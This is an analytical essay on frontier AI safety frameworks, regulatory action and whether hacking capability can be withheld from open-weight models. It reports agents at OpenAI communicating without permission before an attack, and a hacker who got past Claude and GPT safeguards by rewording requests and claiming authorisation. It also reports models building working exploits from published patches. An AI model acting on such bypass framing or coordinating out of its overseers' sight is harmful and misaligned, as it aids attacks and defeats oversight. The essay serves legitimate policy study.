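Of the documents AI companies publish, safety frameworks should make their future conduct easiest to predict. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI rated twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments ("we will") scoring higher than tentative ones ("we may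 consider"). SaferAI published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

The criteria fall into four groups that count equally. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average 34%.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
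| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company is reckless. A fairer standard is what competitors have already promised. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median score. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

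Stelling and colleagues rated what companies wrote, so a company with good practices would do badly if it wrote little about them. They also checked whether a promise existed without judging its quality, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that was far too high. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

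A simple public grade might also mislead, because raters disagree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Someone choosing between the two companies would first have to decide whether promises or other evidence of safety work mattered more.

### Promises that companies rewrite

The companies can change these documents, and several have weakened them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

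In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. The revision also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several companies adopt that rule, one such release could lead all of them to relax their requirements.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had rated. According to *Time*, the new version dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. Anthropic argued that stopping would not help anyone if its competitors continued. The new version also introduced the periodic risk reports that METR has since reviewed, which gave outsiders a good deal of new evidence.

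SB 53 was supposed to make such promises harder to break. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had already broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had put in its "high" category for hacking ability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune. Although this is an allegation and not a finding, the dispute shows that unclear wording in a framework can protect the company that wrote it.

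A company can also make some commitments outside the document the state enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its older policy. Stelling and colleagues rated the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If California can enforce only the framework, commitments that appear only in the older policy may remain voluntary.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by Chinese and international experts, assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker on verification and accountability than on setting up institutions. It recommends that countries coordinate their checks so that outsiders can compare companies' commitments and track them over time.

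### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

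Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This outside evidence may have pushed the company to act, but the timing doesn't prove it, since Anthropic had its own data and may already have planned the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic also avoided accepting METR's suggestion that the July models might have crossed the line.

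The choice of document may matter more than the timing. A company that misleads investors in a securities filing can be sued by those who lost money, and its lawyers check such filings closely. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the acceleration as less than twofold without conveying how unsure the company was. Investors may have received the plainer statement because they have stronger legal protection than ordinary readers.

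The training delay and release pause that Anthropic announced the same month are changes in conduct, but the company can end them when it chooses. Outsiders learned from the threshold that something important had changed, but it gave no one the power to decide what should happen next.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Officials have responded to the events of 2026 more forcefully than customers have. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News said in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the investigation had begun that summer and reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

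*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC didn't need a new AI law to do this, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could make published promises more binding. If a company tells customers that it monitors every agent and it doesn't, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even if SB 53 doesn't cover it. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force changes to the design of its models.

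On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's own account could help the state, because in it OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission weeks before the attack.

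The toxic inventory seems to have worked in roughly this way, with officials acting on information that most people never read. Using disclosures this way also gives companies a reason to write less. OpenAI published a detailed timeline that no American law required, and less than three months later it was a defendant. A court could reduce that risk by counting prompt disclosure toward a smaller penalty and silence toward a larger one.

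Neither case has produced a ruling, and a ruling alone would not show that publishing information makes companies safer. A company might respond to a large penalty by improving its safeguards or by having lawyers remove anything specific from its next framework.

### Measuring whether conduct changes

SaferAI rated the frameworks just before SB 53 took effect, which gives researchers a baseline they lacked for toxic releases. They could repeat the rating with the same criteria and without telling the raters which version was newer. If the median score rose from 20% to 35% among companies with the law's heavier duties, but only from 12% to 14% among exempt companies, the law could plausibly account for about 13 points of the improvement. If both groups gained 15 points, something else would probably be responsible.

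Even better documents would not show whether companies keep their promises. An examiner could list every testable promise in a company's framework, such as a deadline for a risk assessment, and check each against internal records. If the company had kept 38 of 40, its framework would be a useful guide to its conduct. If it had kept only 20, or if the framework contained only five testable promises, readers would have little reason to rely on it.

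Researchers could test how safety information affects customers by randomly giving some corporate buyers a one-page comparison of developers' safety records, others the full system cards and a third group neither, then comparing which products they choose. A clear shift among buyers who read the one-page version would support simple ratings. If all three groups bought the same products, regulators should stop expecting the market to reward careful developers.

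The lawsuit against OpenAI may provide the most direct evidence, because a court can make the company hand over internal messages. Those messages might show that staff delayed or changed a model because a published commitment required it, or that nobody consulted the framework until after the attack.

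## Whether a capability can be held back

A company may follow its safety framework and withhold a dangerous model, but another developer can still make the same ability public. In 2026, hacking became the main test of whether companies can hold back a capability, because several of them tried to limit it at different points. Their limits delayed its spread by a few months at most.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

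The earliest stage at which an ability can be limited is training. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights on November 4. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not add to what freely available models could already do.

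Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had traced the model's growing hacking ability to security exercises in reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage after the main pre-training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. Moonshot gave the model the program, its source code and a short hint, and allowed it three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

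A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

An attacker might recover the difference by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, solving 81% in three attempts would mean a 42.5% chance of success per attempt. With five attempts, the released model would then solve about 94%, more than the uncut version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they are easy for an attacker to make.

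The small effect is not surprising, because a model needs the same skills to exploit a flaw as programmers need to fix one. It has to understand unfamiliar code, guess where the code will fail and test the guess. The cuts also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned.

By its own count, Moonshot achieved its narrower aim, since a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot also published a comparison with and without the cuts, which few developers do. But a model can stay behind its rivals and still be very good at hacking.

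### Facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering has worked better on specialised knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. These models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but did as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

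However, the filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers supplied them in the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what its developer had removed.

In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest ones, a developer using the filtered data would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match the medical ability of an unfiltered model.

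Both teams used models far smaller than frontier models, and a model that can reason for hours might work out some of the missing facts. Still, their results are consistent with Moonshot's. Much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon comes from specialised texts that most users never need, so a developer can remove it without making the model much less useful to them. But hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which customers pay for.

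### Mythos Preview's head start

Anthropic tried to limit the same ability at release. It began restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, with a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The public got only a filtered model, Fable 5, about two months later.

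Anthropic's lead over other developers of closed models was short. Two models from April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, giving selected security partners early access (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5. In September, Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In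 their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a Chinese rival look careless, though the US government's testers at CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If the comparison with Mythos Preview is fair, the restriction kept this level of ability from becoming widely available for a little under five months, from April 7 to about August 28.

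Filters on closed models don't stop every attacker either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a rather unskilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten policy violations. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and claimed to have permission for a security test. Both models are older than those Fasano and colleagues tested, so newer filters may do better. But a criminal and a legitimate tester can make the same request, as can Narayanan and Kapoor's marketer and fraudster.

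On December 8 Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption (Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). This avoids judging each customer's intentions, but it also stops honest cryptographers. OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in encryption, so a block by one company can't contain the ability for long.

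### Why a computing threshold goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which weakens both the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in many AI laws and bills and the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

In the 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the computation needed after *t* years is

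*C*(*t*) = 10<sup>26</sup> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If *g* is 2.8 and a model needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, an equally capable model would need about an eighth as many in two years, or 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is far below California's threshold. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the halving time of 5 to 14 months.

| Computation halves every | Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years |
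|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

In the first two cases, the model would still exceed Europe's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. In the last, it would escape that too.

A developer can also make an existing model much more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from K3 and solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks. California adds the computing operations used in later training to a model's total, but that total doesn't show how much ability each extra operation added.

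Copying may also save computation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot benefited from computation Anthropic had done, which a count of the operations used to train K3 would not include.

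A fixed threshold can still identify the developers that spend the most, who usually have the strongest models, so it is a reasonable way to decide who must publish a safety framework. It is much less suitable for keeping a particular ability out of circulation, because developers who catch up later will need less computation. Officials could lower the threshold each year, but the law would then cover more and more small developers.

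### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a public closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

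Estimates of the lag in hacking are mostly longer. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

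| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models as a group | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

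A longer lag in hacking than in general ability could mean that limits on hacking ability are working, but the evidence is mixed. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the opposite pattern. The model's general ability was comparable to that of a closed model released six months earlier, while its hacking ability was comparable to that of one released only four months earlier. The lag in a given ability may depend more on what a developer chooses to train for than on what its rivals restrict.

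It is also unclear whether the gap will close. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate of the doubling time for the best public models is 3.6 months, which would leave open models slightly further behind each year. All these figures are for released models, so the gap between open models and what companies have in private is larger.

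UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) found that open models' lag had stayed about the same, while the models had become much more capable. On a simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These numbers are too small to show which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders. Neither model broke into the hardest network, although two OpenAI models had done so. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

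About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 under tight controls, anyone could download a model that did as well as Mythos 5 on these tests, even though the downloadable model's developer had removed hacking material from its training.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or supervise their use, because the copies are on other people's computers. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability, it can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

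The size of the best open models limits who can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. An ordinary computer has far less, so most people use such models through a hosting company, which could apply its own filters. A determined attacker can avoid those filters by renting suitable machines and running the model directly.

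Many American businesses already depend on open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. That total doesn't show how much of the use came from American customers or involved Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to customise. According to The Record, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

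These examples show that the use of Chinese models extends well beyond hobbyists, but not what share of American companies use them. A ban on new use would be easier to enforce against companies like these than against criminals, who could keep their copies. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban this summer and decided against it.

### What a few months are worth

Supporters of limits see the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Their best evidence is the 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing, which defenders could start fixing before attackers had a comparable model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's most advanced closed models in 2027, which gives organisations a rough deadline for preparing.

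Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to improve defences instead. Others doubt that the danger was as large as Anthropic suggested. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change. A rush of critical flaws in popular software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

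October's events don't settle the argument, because a rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them, but it can also give attackers more to work with. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computation, the model worked out what flaws they repaired and built an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. The attack worked on six recent Firefox releases.

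A head start therefore helps much less if fixes reach users slowly. Suppose that every two months, half of the computers still exposed to a flaw receive the fix. After five months, 18% remain exposed. If it takes ten months to fix half of them, as it might in a hospital with old equipment, 71% remain exposed after five months.

Limits also hinder defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review, and most such teams were not Glasswing partners. If the best American models refuse these requests, the teams may do the same work with a Chinese model that has weaker safeguards.

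Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that restricting models could gain more than a few months, and the experience with Mythos Preview supports their view. But a few months are valuable when defenders have a list of flaws and can fix them. The case for a short delay is weaker for dangers without a comparable fix, such as a new pathogen. For those dangers, supporters of limits have to rely more on keeping the knowledge out of models, and the filtering experiments give some reason to think this is possible.

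### Putting the delay to the test

Anthropic and its partners could measure how useful Mythos Preview's head start was. For each serious flaw, they could record when they found it, when a fix came out and when most users had installed it. Researchers could then give GLM-5.3 the unfixed software and see which of the flaws it finds. If it found 1,000, and most users had installed fixes for 800 of them before August 28, the restriction probably prevented many attacks. If most users had installed fixes for only 100, the head start was mostly wasted.

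To test filtering, a developer could train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one without security material, and let an outside team try to restore the missing ability. If restoring it cost $10 million, the filter would stop most criminals but not a government, while at $1,000 it would stop almost nobody.

Cyberattack investigators could also record which model the attacker used, when the evidence survives. If serious attacks rose sharply after each major open-weight release and most of the attackers had used the new model, the case for delaying such releases would be much stronger. If attackers mostly used older models or closed ones with filters, further limits on new open models would do little to reduce attacks.
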